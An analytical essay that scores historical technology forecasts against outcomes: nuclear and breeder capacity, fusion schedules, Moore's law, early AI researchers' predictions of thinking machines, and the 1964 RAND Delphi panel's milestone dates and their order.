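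Forecasters responded by cutting their forecasts, but for some time not by enough. A 1977 IAEA article put nuclear growth in developing countries at half the potential market the agency had estimated three years earlier. In 1978 a British minister told Parliament that the government envisaged at most about 40 GW of nuclear capacity in the United Kingdom by 2000 (Hansard, 1978), but the country had about 13 GW in 2000.

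Forecasters then cut their projections too far. US government projections of nuclear power in 2000 were too low even as late as 1999, Nuclear Engineering International reports, because nobody in the early 1990s had foreseen that owners would extend the lives of old reactors and shorten maintenance shutdowns. Nuclear forecasts therefore erred in both directions. Lowering the 1999 projection to correct for the overestimates of the 1970s would have made it less accurate.

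### France and Italy

The European Commission's late-1970s projections of nuclear capacity were close for France but far off for Italy. Hansard's *European Community Nuclear Programmes* gives the Commission's figures, which had France growing from 4.6 GW at the end of 1977 to 58 GW by the end of 1990, and Italy from 0.6 GW to 33.4 GW. France reached about 56 GW. Italy had none, because its voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and its last reactors closed in 1990.

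French planners overestimated electricity demand, but the state owned the utility, and the government kept ordering reactors when demand fell short. Global Chance argues that the country has had too much nuclear capacity ever since. The French and Italian figures are best read as official plans, which France carried out and Italy dropped. The Commission's figures also implied that Italy would have five times as much nuclear capacity as Belgium in 1990, but Belgium finished well ahead, with about 5.5 GW against a projected 6.4. Much the same reactors were available in all three countries, so a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the technology could still have ranked the countries wrongly.

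### Breeders

For ordinary reactors, forecasters were predicting how fast an existing technology would spread. Breeder reactors were harder to forecast. A breeder makes more fuel than it consumes by turning the common form of uranium, most of which ordinary reactors leave unused, into plutonium. The AEC told Kennedy in 1962 that breeders were "some years away" and that only they could secure energy for future generations. In 1971 President Nixon promised a successful American demonstration by 1980. An IAEA article from the early 1970s predicted no commercial breakthrough before 1985.

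In their reference case, Goodman and Krymm projected 1 GW of breeder reactors in 1980, 43 GW in 1990 and 856 GW in 2000, excluding the communist countries. The 2000 figure is more than twice the capacity of all the world's reactors today. Actual breeder capacity in 2000 was well under 1 GW. Congress ended the American demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 1983, before it was finished. France completed a full-size breeder, the 1.2 GW Superphénix, which started up in the mid-1980s and closed permanently about a decade later, after leaks and long stoppages. Most breeders use liquid sodium coolant, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. A sodium fire shut Japan's Monju breeder in 1995, less than two years after it first ran.

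Breeders were also late because the world had less use for them than expected. Their economic case rested on a shortage of uranium. Goodman and Krymm calculated that known reserves of cheap ore would be almost exhausted by 1990, based on their forecast of about 1,100 GW of nuclear capacity outside the communist countries by then. The whole world, including the communist countries, had only 326 GW in 1990, so the shortage never arrived and utilities had no need to pay more for a breeder. The breeder forecast was therefore wrong partly because the general nuclear forecast was wrong, and partly because of its own errors.

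The early price estimates should have been a warning, because some were for reactors that nobody had built at anything like the size being priced. Michaelis's 1967 article gives 0.45 cents per kilowatt-hour for the light-water reactors then on sale, about 0.4 cents for high-temperature gas reactors, and 0.32 cents for breeders. The two cheaper types were the unproven ones. The shuttle's designers made the same kind of estimate, and theirs was too low by a factor of twelve.

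### Fusion and its budget

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. To do this, experimenters must heat a gas to over a hundred million degrees and keep it from touching the walls of its container, usually with magnets. The most common device is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber inside powerful magnetic coils.

American planners tied their fusion dates to funding. In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the AEC's research, set out five budget paths to a demonstration power plant. At the highest level of effort the planners thought useful, the plant would run in 1990. Three successively cheaper paths gave dates of 1993, 1998 and 2005. On the fifth, which held spending roughly level, they thought the plant might never be built. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by the turn of the century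 and called for the budget to double within several years.

Fusion research did not get the money its forecasts depended on. American spending on magnetic fusion peaked at nearly half a billion dollars in 1984 and had fallen by about half by 1997, before adjusting for inflation. From the late 1980s, it was below even the flat budget that planners had expected to produce no fusion plant at all. Money limited European plans from the start. The European Commission (1978) thanked its advisers for a compromise between "ambitious technical proposals and realistic financial constraints".

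Fusion researchers often cite the 1976 plan to argue that fusion is late because governments never paid for it. They are right that nobody tested the plan. Its forecast of a plant in 1998 depended on rising budgets, so falling budgets did not refute it, just as they did not refute the 1969 date for Mars. Unlike NASA's 1959 targets, the plan also included an explicit warning that there might never be a plant if spending stayed level. With the money it received, the programme achieved about what its planners had predicted.

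It is much more doubtful that the full budget would have produced a plant by 1998. The planners had to assume that each machine would work well enough to justify the next, and the ones that governments did pay for fell short. Princeton's large tokamak, which opened in 1982, was meant to produce as much fusion power as its operators put in to heat the gas. At its best, in 1994, it produced about a quarter as much. The larger European machine in England reached two-thirds in 1997. One reason was that the hot gas lost its heat faster the harder it was heated, which experimenters discovered around 1980, after the plan was written. More money could have bought bigger machines sooner to make up for this, but even with that money, the planners in 1976 could not have known how big the machines had to be.

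ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, is a better test of the funding argument because seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, agreed to pay for it. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to start it up in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research begins in 2034, and experiments with the fuel mixture that a power plant would burn begin in 2039. Splitting the manufacturing among the partners caused some of the delay, as did faults in major components. The project was funded and most of the physics was already understood, yet it slipped 18 years, which makes it hard to believe that money alone would have been enough to meet the 1976 dates.

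Fusion research has made progress. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnets, got about 3.2 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet by hitting it with 2.1 megajoules of laser energy. The lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid. Several private companies now promise power plants by the early 2030s or sooner. As of late 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid, and the slowest dated path in the 1976 plan is 21 years overdue.

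Ordinary nuclear power has hardly grown since the old forecasts' target dates. At the end of 2024 the world had 417 reactors with a total capacity of 377 GW, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* (2025). The IAEA's high projection for 2050 is now 992 GW, a little over a quarter of the capacity it once thought most likely for 2000.

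## Which computing forecasts of the same years came true?

Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, correctly forecast in 1965 how fast the number of components on a chip would grow over the next ten years. He extended a trend from only five data points and predicted far faster growth than the nuclear forecasters, who extended a growth rate with a long record and came out ten times too high. The slower version he issued in 1975 held, on some measures, for half a century. Around the time of his first forecast, several of the best-known researchers in computing predicted when machines would think, and they were wrong by decades.

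### Components on a chip

An integrated circuit, or chip, is one piece of silicon carrying many transistors and other components. Moore's forecast was about cost. For small circuits, doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each, because the silicon and its package cost much the same either way. Larger circuits are more likely to have a defect, so a smaller share of the finished chips work and the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50. By then, engineers could fit about 60 on a chip in the laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015).

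The number of components per chip at which each component cost least had been doubling every year. As the Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts, Moore drew a line through points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. He forecast 65,000 components for that year, close to the 65,536 that sixteen doublings from a single transistor in 1959 would give. He was sure of the rate over the short term and "a bit more uncertain" beyond that, though he saw no reason for it to change within ten years.

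He also checked that such a chip could be built. Manufacturers could already place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would fit on a quarter of a square inch. He argued that heat would not be a problem, because smaller parts could run faster on the same power per unit of area. In his view, the chip required only engineering, not fundamental research.

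Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had roughly doubled every year. His newest example was a memory chip storing 16,384 bits, or about 65,000 components, counting four per bit. But he had changed the test. In 1965 he forecast the complexity of chips with the lowest cost per component, while in 1975 he plotted the most complex chips on sale, which is an easier test to pass.

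Moore's revision of his forecast is the more impressive part of the 1975 speech. He split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed the components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, mainly wasting less of the surface on gaps and wiring. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, and he thought designers could gain another factor of four at most. So he forecast that by the end of the decade the number of components per chip would double every two years instead of every year, and that chips would hold several million components by 1985.

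Memory chips with a little over two million components went on sale at about that time. Yearly doubling would have given 67 million, about thirty times as many.

The two-year doubling rate then held for decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that every two years gives 109 billion in 2022, and Nvidia's largest processor that year, the H100, had 80 billion. The forecast was about a quarter too high, which is remarkably close after 51 years, although part of the growth came from making the chip nearly seventy times bigger.

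Other trends associated with Moore's law stopped or slowed sooner. Processors' clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, when transistors had become so small that they leaked current even when switched off, and shrinking them further produced more heat. The cost of a transistor, the subject of the 1965 article, has fallen much more slowly since the early 2010s by most industry estimates. Makers now keep the count rising partly by joining several chips in one package. Moore wrote in 1965 that building large systems out of smaller, connected pieces might prove more economical.

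### Why the trend lasted

Customers paid for each step in chip development, because a chip with twice as many components was useful in the year it came out. Its sales helped pay for the next factory, whereas a Mars ship or a breeder reactor earns nothing until it is finished. Early customers were largely the armed forces and NASA. Moore wrote in 1965 that integrated circuits were almost mandatory in new military systems, and he cited Apollo as proof of their reliability. By the time Congress cut NASA's budget, computer companies were buying chips too, and makers of calculators and watches soon followed, so no single customer could end the trend the way Congress ended the plans for Mars.

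Chip makers also came to plan around Moore's law. From the early 1990s the American industry published roadmaps of the dimensions that makers of lenses, chemicals and machinery would have to reach, and in which years. An international version continued until 2016. When the IEEE, an engineers' association, reprinted Moore's article in 2006, it described the law as a "self-fulfilling prophecy". That is partly right, because the later doublings were partly the result of an official plan. But the roadmaps came after three decades of doubling, so they cannot explain how it began. NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission also had schedules, which did not ensure that their forecasts came true.

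Moore's success does not show that a measured trend is a safe basis for a forecast. The nuclear forecasters had a much longer record of electricity demand than his five points, and they were still wrong. It probably mattered more that Moore knew why his line sloped upwards. In 1975 he saw that one of the causes was running out and lowered his forecast before the slope changed, while the nuclear forecasters lowered theirs late and by too little.

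### Machines that think

The forecasts about machine minds failed even though chips improved. Many of them are now known only through misquotations, so Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts in a study for Open Philanthropy.

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made four predictions for the next ten years, which he published with Allen Newell in 1958. He predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He also predicted that critics would accept music written by a computer as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. He gave all four the same deadline, so he did not predict which would happen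 first.

At the deadline, the best chess program was good enough to enter amateur tournaments. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, thirty years late. It examined about 200 million positions a second, so its win owed a good deal to Moore's law and much less to the general theory of thought that Simon's generation had expected chess to require. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history in which Feigenbaum and McCorduck describe the early researchers' explicit faith that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human intellect. Deep Blue won without that understanding, and it could do nothing except play chess.

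The theorem forecast is harder to date. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. A strict judge could reject that proof because a person had already stated the conjecture, or because few mathematicians thought it important. AI models in 2026 have settled problems that nobody would call minor, so the forecast has now come true, between 29 and 59 years late depending on whether the 1996 proof counts. The music forecast can't be dated at all, because it depended on critics and nobody agreed on which ones. In a 1997 test, an audience rather than a panel of critics took a piece by David Cope's composing program for real Bach.

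Simon's most quoted forecast, published in 1960, is that machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years, or by 1980. Writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant a machine with human-level intelligence in the modern sense. In the same passage, Simon predicted that people would keep some jobs for economic reasons: work in rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving that follow no set procedure, and services where people meet face to face. His prediction of which jobs would be automated last has proved more accurate than his date. No robot in 2026 can do everything a plumber does, but AI models now do a great deal of the open-ended problem solving that Simon expected people to keep.

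I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking, is easier to score because he gave ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means some time between 1972 and 1989. He made this conditional on its happening within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century, meaning one far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years. Nobody had built such a machine by 2004, and nobody has yet. (The machine changed its name along the way, but if 1959 and 1970 refer to roughly the same thing, his date moved back fifteen years while eleven years passed.)

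Good's 1962 argument also predicted the order in which machine intelligence would develop. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only the last million or so in human form, so most of the difficulty must lie in the early part. The main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would follow at many times the expense, and one with a baby Newton's for a small percentage more. People could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a better one. Good remarked that his lizard would be unable to play draughts. But a program by Arthur Samuel was already playing draughts when Good wrote, and machines went on to master chess and much of mathematics without anyone first building one with a lizard's latent intelligence.

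Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. He died in 2016, but the "may" makes the claim impossible to score. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was between 1992 and 1997, when the prediction was plainly false. The part about compartments of intellect would fairly describe AI models in 2026.

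| Claim | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | beat the champion in 1997 |
| Computer proves an important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest, 2026 at the latest |
| Critics admire a computer's music | 1957 | 1967 | too vague to date |
| Most psychological theories are programs | 1957 | 1967 | has not happened |
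| Machines can do any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | has not happened |
| Ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | 2000 | has not happened |
| Few compartments of intellect left to people | 1967 | 1992–97 | arguably true in the 2020s |

The table deliberately omits a famous quotation. In 1970 Life magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. The reporter, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the Stanford robot Shakey as fit to explore the Moon alone, when it could barely get along a straight corridor.

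In a 1961 panel discussion, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was almost certain that within a decade circuits would shrink about as much as they had when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He was much less sure about machines that could handle patterns and vague similarities. He thought these might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components perform a function together and no single component has a describable job, and that people might find it very hard to invent. Two years later he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, which searches for solutions by rules of thumb, and nothing spectacular in that time from simulated networks of nerve cells. This is close to what happened. Better chips came on schedule, programs built on rules of thumb had their commercial success in the 1980s, and neural networks of the kind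 behind today's AI models overtook them only in the 2010s. Shannon was more confident about the advances that came sooner, but he is only one forecaster, and a reader in 1961 had no obvious reason to prefer him to Simon.

### Two surveys from 1973

The famous claims came from a handful of people who volunteered them. A poll published by Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports the 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at adult human level, and for the field to produce a significant industrial spin-off and contribute to the study of the brain.

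Muehlhauser reports that 27% of respondents expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The median respondent therefore expected it between 1992 and 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the options as 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, which would put the median at 2022. Either way, these scientists were far more cautious than Simon or Minsky. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* adds that their median forecast was for a longer wait than in most later surveys, although they had seen fewer decades of failure.

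The quarter of the scientists who predicted human-level intelligence in 20 years were wrong by 1992. The 50-year forecasts came due in 2022, and whether they were wrong depends on the definition of human-level intelligence. The verdict on the 1964 panel's IQ-test machine also depended on a definition. If human-level intelligence means doing as well as an educated adult on written problems, AI models reached it within a few years of 2022. If it includes everything an adult can learn to do, the median forecast was too early. Nobody asked the scientists how sure they were, so the poll can't be used to test their calibration.

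Researchers who gave cautious answers may also have had self-interested reasons. In June 1972 Michie and nine other men met at Lake Como to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of that meeting, argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was too early to speculate about the effects of their work, partly because they feared for their funding.

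Michie also wrote that going down to the tobacconist and back was a much harder mission for a machine than going to the Moon and back, a judgement few of his contemporaries would have shared. The Apollo computer's world was simple enough to describe in equations, and its programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. On the way to the tobacconist, the front door may be locked or the stairs blocked. People underrate such tasks, he thought, because everybody is a grandmaster at walking about and handling things and has forgotten the practice it took. This explains much of what went wrong in the 1950s, when researchers judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it is for a person.

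The second survey, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), was a Delphi study of AI products by researchers at Lockheed's research laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute. They divided the field into areas, imagined products that progress in each might lead to, and asked AI experts when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. The experts also judged whether the products' applications were possible and desirable. The organisers thought machines were still far from matching the complexity of human thought.

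Asking for two dates, one for a prototype and one for commercial use, improved on Simon's style of forecast, because the gap between them can be long enough to change the order in which technologies arrive. A van built by Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich drove itself along an empty motorway in 1987, but the public could not buy rides in driverless cars until about 2020. Narrow programs that gave expert advice reached commercial use much faster. Michie reported in 1973 that a program called DENDRAL already outperformed postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain organic compounds, and by 1986 another, R1, was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by configuring customers' orders. The prototypes of the self-driving van and R1 came less than a decade apart, but their commercial use came about four decades apart.

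### How much should old hype count?

Muehlhauser began his study because he had encountered the argument that AI researchers have always been too optimistic, so we should expect today's forecasts to be too optimistic as well. He came to think that the history supports this argument less than people suppose, but he did not estimate how much to discount today's forecasts. The hype peaked from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs such as R1 that captured specialists' knowledge of a narrow task. Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against promising too much again.

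Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have been taken in. He thinks he might well have been if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI for RAND that Muehlhauser found largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he can't know this, since he read Dreyfus with fifty years of hindsight. The test is also generous because a reader in 1965 could as easily have spent the 40 hours on worse critics, such as the librarian Mortimer Taube, whom Muehlhauser gave up on after four chapters.

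Published forecasts are a poor basis for a numerical correction to AI timelines. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a collection of 65 predictions of human-level AI came from three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection moved in some of the same circles, and Muehlhauser suspected that searching another network, such as machine-learning researchers, would have turned up a fairly different set. A discount calculated from these 65 predictions would mostly measure the optimism of the people whose forecasts were easiest to find.

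## What did the 1964 RAND panel expect, and in what order did things happen?

Most early forecasts of thinking machines came from people who volunteered them in their own words. Gordon and Helmer questioned experts on space, automation and science in the same year and by the same method, so their study allows a fairly direct test of whether things happen in the order experts expect.

The organisers approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of those 82 had ties to RAND, which ran the study; 35 were employees and 7 were consultants. Engineers and physical scientists were the largest groups. The rest included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

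Six panels took one subject each: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14.5 people answered each one. The respondents often changed between rounds. Only 21% of the space panel answered all four questionnaires, and 45% answered just one. This was a weakness because people who answer once have nothing to revise, and Gordon and Helmer listed it first among the criticisms of their own study.

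The panellists also wrote the list of things to forecast. In the first questionnaire, the organisers asked the science panel for breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, a wording that invites people to name what they hope for. The panel made 49 suggestions, of which 31 reached the final chart. The automation panel's second questionnaire included pocket-sized high-speed computers and a permanent phone number for every person, but neither is among that panel's final 25 items. The organisers dropped some questions when the first answers were far apart and they thought the question relatively unimportant.

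### The world of 1984 and the world of 2000

Gordon and Helmer used the panel's median dates to describe the world in particular years. By 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, crews would have flown past Mars and Venus, and laboratories would be working in deep space. On Earth, machines would translate languages, and automated libraries would find and copy material for researchers. By 2000 people would have landed on Mars and would be making rocket propellant on the Moon. Fusion would supply energy, doctors would be able to immunise people against bacterial and viral diseases in general, and there would be "high-IQ machines".

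Gordon (2016) reviewed the list himself in *The Delphi Method*. He counted thirteen forecasts as on target, including oral contraceptives, automated translation, X-ray lasers and synthetic proteins. His "big misses" were fusion power, general immunisation, limited weather control, a crewed Mars landing, and a world population below 6 billion in 2000. (The population panel's median was 5.1 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.) He called the review cursory, and it gives no arrival dates. At least one of the successes was hardly a forecast, because American regulators had approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, four years before the study came out. The panel's median date for effective fertility control by a pill "or other simple and inexpensive means" was 1970. Perhaps the panel meant cheap enough for poor countries, but the wording does not require that.

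### How sure the experts were

The study contains two measurements of uncertainty, the first of which is how much the experts disagreed. Across the panels, the interquartile range of the forecasts was on average about as long as the median predicted wait for the event, and the median sat about a third of the way along that range. So if the median forecast put an event *x* years away, about a quarter of the experts would expect it in less than 2*x*/3 years, and another quarter in more than 5*x*/3 years.

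Fusion fits this rule almost exactly. The median date was 1986, 22 years after the 1964 forecast, so the rule predicts a range from about 1979 to 2001. The panel's range was 1980 to 2000.

The other measurement is of each expert's own uncertainty. An expert's wait for the 90% year was typically 1.8 times the wait for the even-odds year, and most ratios fell between 1.6 and 2.0. The even-odds wait for fusion power was 22 years, which makes the 90% wait about 40 years (22 × 1.8), so the typical science panellist should have been about 90% sure of fusion power by 2004.

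Because that ratio varied so little, the median and 90% dates put events in nearly the same order. If one event was expected in 20 years and another in 24, the extremes of the ratio would put their 90% dates 40 and 38 years away, so the order could flip. But with ratios between 1.6 and 2.0, the order can't flip if one wait is more than a quarter longer than the other. Being surer of an event and expecting it sooner were therefore practically the same judgement, and the median dates contain nearly all the information in the forecasts.

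Agreement among the experts was a poor guide to which long-range developments would happen. The science panel's range was 13 years wide for weather control (1987 to 2000) and 17 years wide for general immunisation, and neither has happened. Its range for the repair of hereditary defects was the widest of the three, at 20 years, but that item has the best record.

### Twenty items and when they came

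Gordon and Helmer printed some median dates as numbers and showed the rest on charts, in order of date. Where they printed no number, the table below gives a range based on the nearest numbered items on the same panel's list and on their descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000. For example, the median for the Mars landing must lie between 1984 and 1990, because the landing appears in their description of 2000 but not of 1984, and it comes before an item with a median of 1990.

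The last column gives another date that a reasonable judge might choose.

| Milestone | Panel | Median date | Arrival | Other reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | Space | 1968 | 1969 | |
| Crewed Moon landing | Space | 1968–70 | 1969 | |
| Shops linked to banks | Automation | 1974–79 | 1974 | |
| Automated search of legal information | Automation | 1974–79 | 1973 | |
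| Translator with correct grammar | Automation | 1974–79 | 2016 | 1970, if rough output counts |
| Automated rapid transit | Automation | 1974–79 | 1981 | 1968, with a driver aboard |
| Reusable orbiting spacecraft | Space | 1970–84 | 1981 | |
| Implanted artificial organs | Science | 1975–83 | 1982 | 1958, for a pacemaker |
| Crewed flights past Mars and Venus | Space | 1970–84 | open | |
| Permanent Moon base | Space | 1970–84 | open | |
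| X-ray and gamma-ray lasers | Science | 1983–86 | 1984 | open, if it must be both |
| Fusion power | Science | 1986 | open | |
| Crewed Mars landing | Space | 1984–90 | open | |
| Probe out of the solar system | Space | 1984–90 | 1983 | 2012, for interstellar space |
| Self-replicating molecules | Science | 1986–90 | 1986 | 2010, for a synthetic genome |
| Regional weather control | Science | 1990 | open | |
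| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | Automation | 1990 | 2026 | open, if 150 is not enough |
| General immunisation | Science | 1994 | open | |
| Repair of hereditary defects | Science | 2000 | 2000 | 2023, for an approved gene-editing treatment |
| Self-driving cars | Automation | 1990–2010 | 2020 | open, if it needs automated highways |

The satellite date is July 1969, when the international consortium Intelsat completed its global coverage by putting a satellite into service over the Indian Ocean, about three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. The link between shops and banks dates from terminals that a savings bank installed in supermarkets in Lincoln, Nebraska, though most shops had no such terminals until much later. Lexis, a commercial service for searching legal texts, opened in 1973. The transit date is for a driverless line in Kobe, Japan, and the artificial organ is the Jarvik-7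 heart, which kept its first patient alive for 112 days.

The translator's date is the most arguable in the table. The US Air Force was using machine translation by 1970, but the output was rough. The table uses 2016, when Google moved its translation service to neural networks and the grammar became mostly right. For hereditary defects, the table uses 2000, the date of a Paris trial in which doctors gave infants with a fatal immune disorder a working copy of the faulty gene. Most of the children recovered, but several later developed leukaemia because of the treatment. The date still seems fair because the panel had asked only for feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance".

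The table omits items nobody could date, such as education becoming "a respectable leisure pastime". It also omits a Pluto fly-by. A robot probe passed Pluto in 2015, but Gordon and Helmer elsewhere described the forecast as a crewed flight. Where there were separate Soviet and American versions of the same feat, the table lists it once, under the country that did it first. This makes the space panel look more accurate, because it expected the Soviet Union to be first to bring two craft together in orbit and first to send a crew round the Moon. American astronauts did both first, and no Soviet crew ever went round the Moon.

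### Half sure and nearly sure

If the experts were well calibrated, about ten of the twenty items should have arrived by their median dates. The table gives some medians as ranges. Nine items arrived in time if we use the latest date in each range, and five did if we use the earliest. So the median dates were too early, but perhaps not by much.

The 90% dates were much worse. At 1.8 times the median wait, all of them had passed by 2018 except those for the hereditary repairs, which have since arrived, and the self-driving cars, which perhaps have. About eighteen of the twenty items should have arrived by their 90% dates, but only twelve did using the latest medians, and ten using the earliest. The eight clear failures would still have missed their dates at a ratio of 2.0.

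Three of those eight are crewed space missions that depended on NASA's budget, so they are not independent. Counting them as one failure leaves six failures in eighteen. Well-calibrated forecasters would do that badly less than 1% of the time if the other items were independent. The 90% dates here come from a typical ratio rather than each item's own answers, which could introduce some error, but not enough to explain this many failures.

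The panel was overconfident, but its errors were uneven. Roughly half the items came about when expected, and most of the others came decades late or have not come at all. If the experts had all been too optimistic by a common factor, nearly everything would have come late by a similar proportion. They could not tell which items would miss their dates, or at least did not act on it, judging by the ratio of 90% date to median, which was much the same for those items as for the others.

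### Scoring the order

Twenty items make 190 pairs. In 31 pairs from different panels, the expected dates overlap or coincide, so the panels implied no order. In another 14, neither item has arrived, which leaves 145 pairs to score.

| Pairs | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Order agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within space | 15 | 3 | 3 | 83% |
| Within automation | 12 | 3 | 0 | 80% |
| Within science | 14 | 4 | 3 | 78% |
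| Across panels | 75 | 19 | 8 | 80% |
| All | 116 | 29 | 14 | 80% |

Guessing would almost never give 80% on a list this long. Replacing any one arrival date with the other reading in the table keeps the score between 77% and 84%. Comparisons across panels were as accurate as comparisons within them, which is mildly surprising, since space engineers and biologists had no shared sense of what "1986" meant and no occasion to discuss their forecasts with each other.

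But some of the pairs the panels got right were easy, such as putting Apollo ahead of gene repair. The panels expected satellite communications and the Moon landing within six years, and the United States was already funding both. The panels correctly ordered all 37 pairs that include either item. Without those two items, order agreement falls to 73%.

The same pattern is clearer when the list is split in half. The panel expected the first ten items in the table by about 1984 and most of the other ten after that.

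| Pairs | Right | Wrong | Order agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both items in the earlier half | 23 | 2 | 92% |
| One item from each half | 75 | 14 | 84% |
| Both items in the later half | 18 | 13 | 58% |

For developments the experts thought were about twenty years away or more, their predicted order was little help in telling which would come first. Random guessing on a list of ten would match or beat their 58% agreement about a third of the time. That figure also depends on how two items are interpreted. It drops to 39% if the laser item requires a gamma-ray laser, which nobody has built, and rises to 68% if the self-driving car item requires automated highways. Ten items are too few to show either that the experts had no skill at this range or that they had much.

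Someone in 1964 who assumed that the items the experts were surer of would happen first would have been right about four times in five over the whole list. For items far enough away that their order was an interesting question, that person would have been right much closer to half the time.

### A few items did most of the damage

In 21 of the 29 wrong pairs, the panels put a milestone that has not happened yet ahead of one that has. The Moon base and the flights past Mars and Venus account for five of these pairs each, and fusion and the Mars landing for four each. The translator accounts for another five wrong pairs, because the panels expected it in the 1970s and it came in 2016, after the X-ray laser, the self-replicating molecules and the gene repairs.

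The panels expected a Moon base before self-replicating molecules and the repair of hereditary defects. Both of those have happened, and there is still no base. They expected fusion four years before the IQ-test machine and fourteen before the gene repairs. In each case the experts put a large engineering project ahead of work in a laboratory or on a computer. Money explains part of this, since NASA never got the budget for a base, and fusion researchers did not get the funds their schedules assumed. But the panels were asked when things would happen, so their forecasts should have accounted for the risk of losing funding.

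The space panel's oddest forecast was that people would land on Mars and return before anyone sent a small instrument package out of the solar system. This was understandable in 1964, because leaving the solar system by rocket power alone takes a great deal of speed, and the panel may have assumed that only much larger rockets could supply it. Mathematicians had already shown that a craft could gain speed by swinging past a planet, but mission planners had barely begun to use the idea. NASA's Pioneer 10, launched in 1972, gained its extra speed from Jupiter and passed the orbit of Neptune in 1983. NASA's *The Report of the National Commission on Space* noted in the middle of that decade that another probe had sent back pictures of Uranus and was flying on to Neptune. By then, no astronaut had been beyond the Moon.

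Apollo's planners had similarly avoided the need for an enormous rocket by using a small lander. A clever method can bring one milestone forward by years without speeding up nearby milestones on the list. Experts who rank milestones by the size of the machine each seems to need will then get the order wrong.

### Why the space panel agreed

The space specialists agreed closely about the near future, with quartile ranges of 1967 to 1970 for a global satellite system and 1970 to 1974 for the inspection of satellites by astronauts. They agreed less about later developments, with ranges of 1980 to 2020 for making propellant on the Moon and 1985 to "never" for passenger rockets between distant cities.

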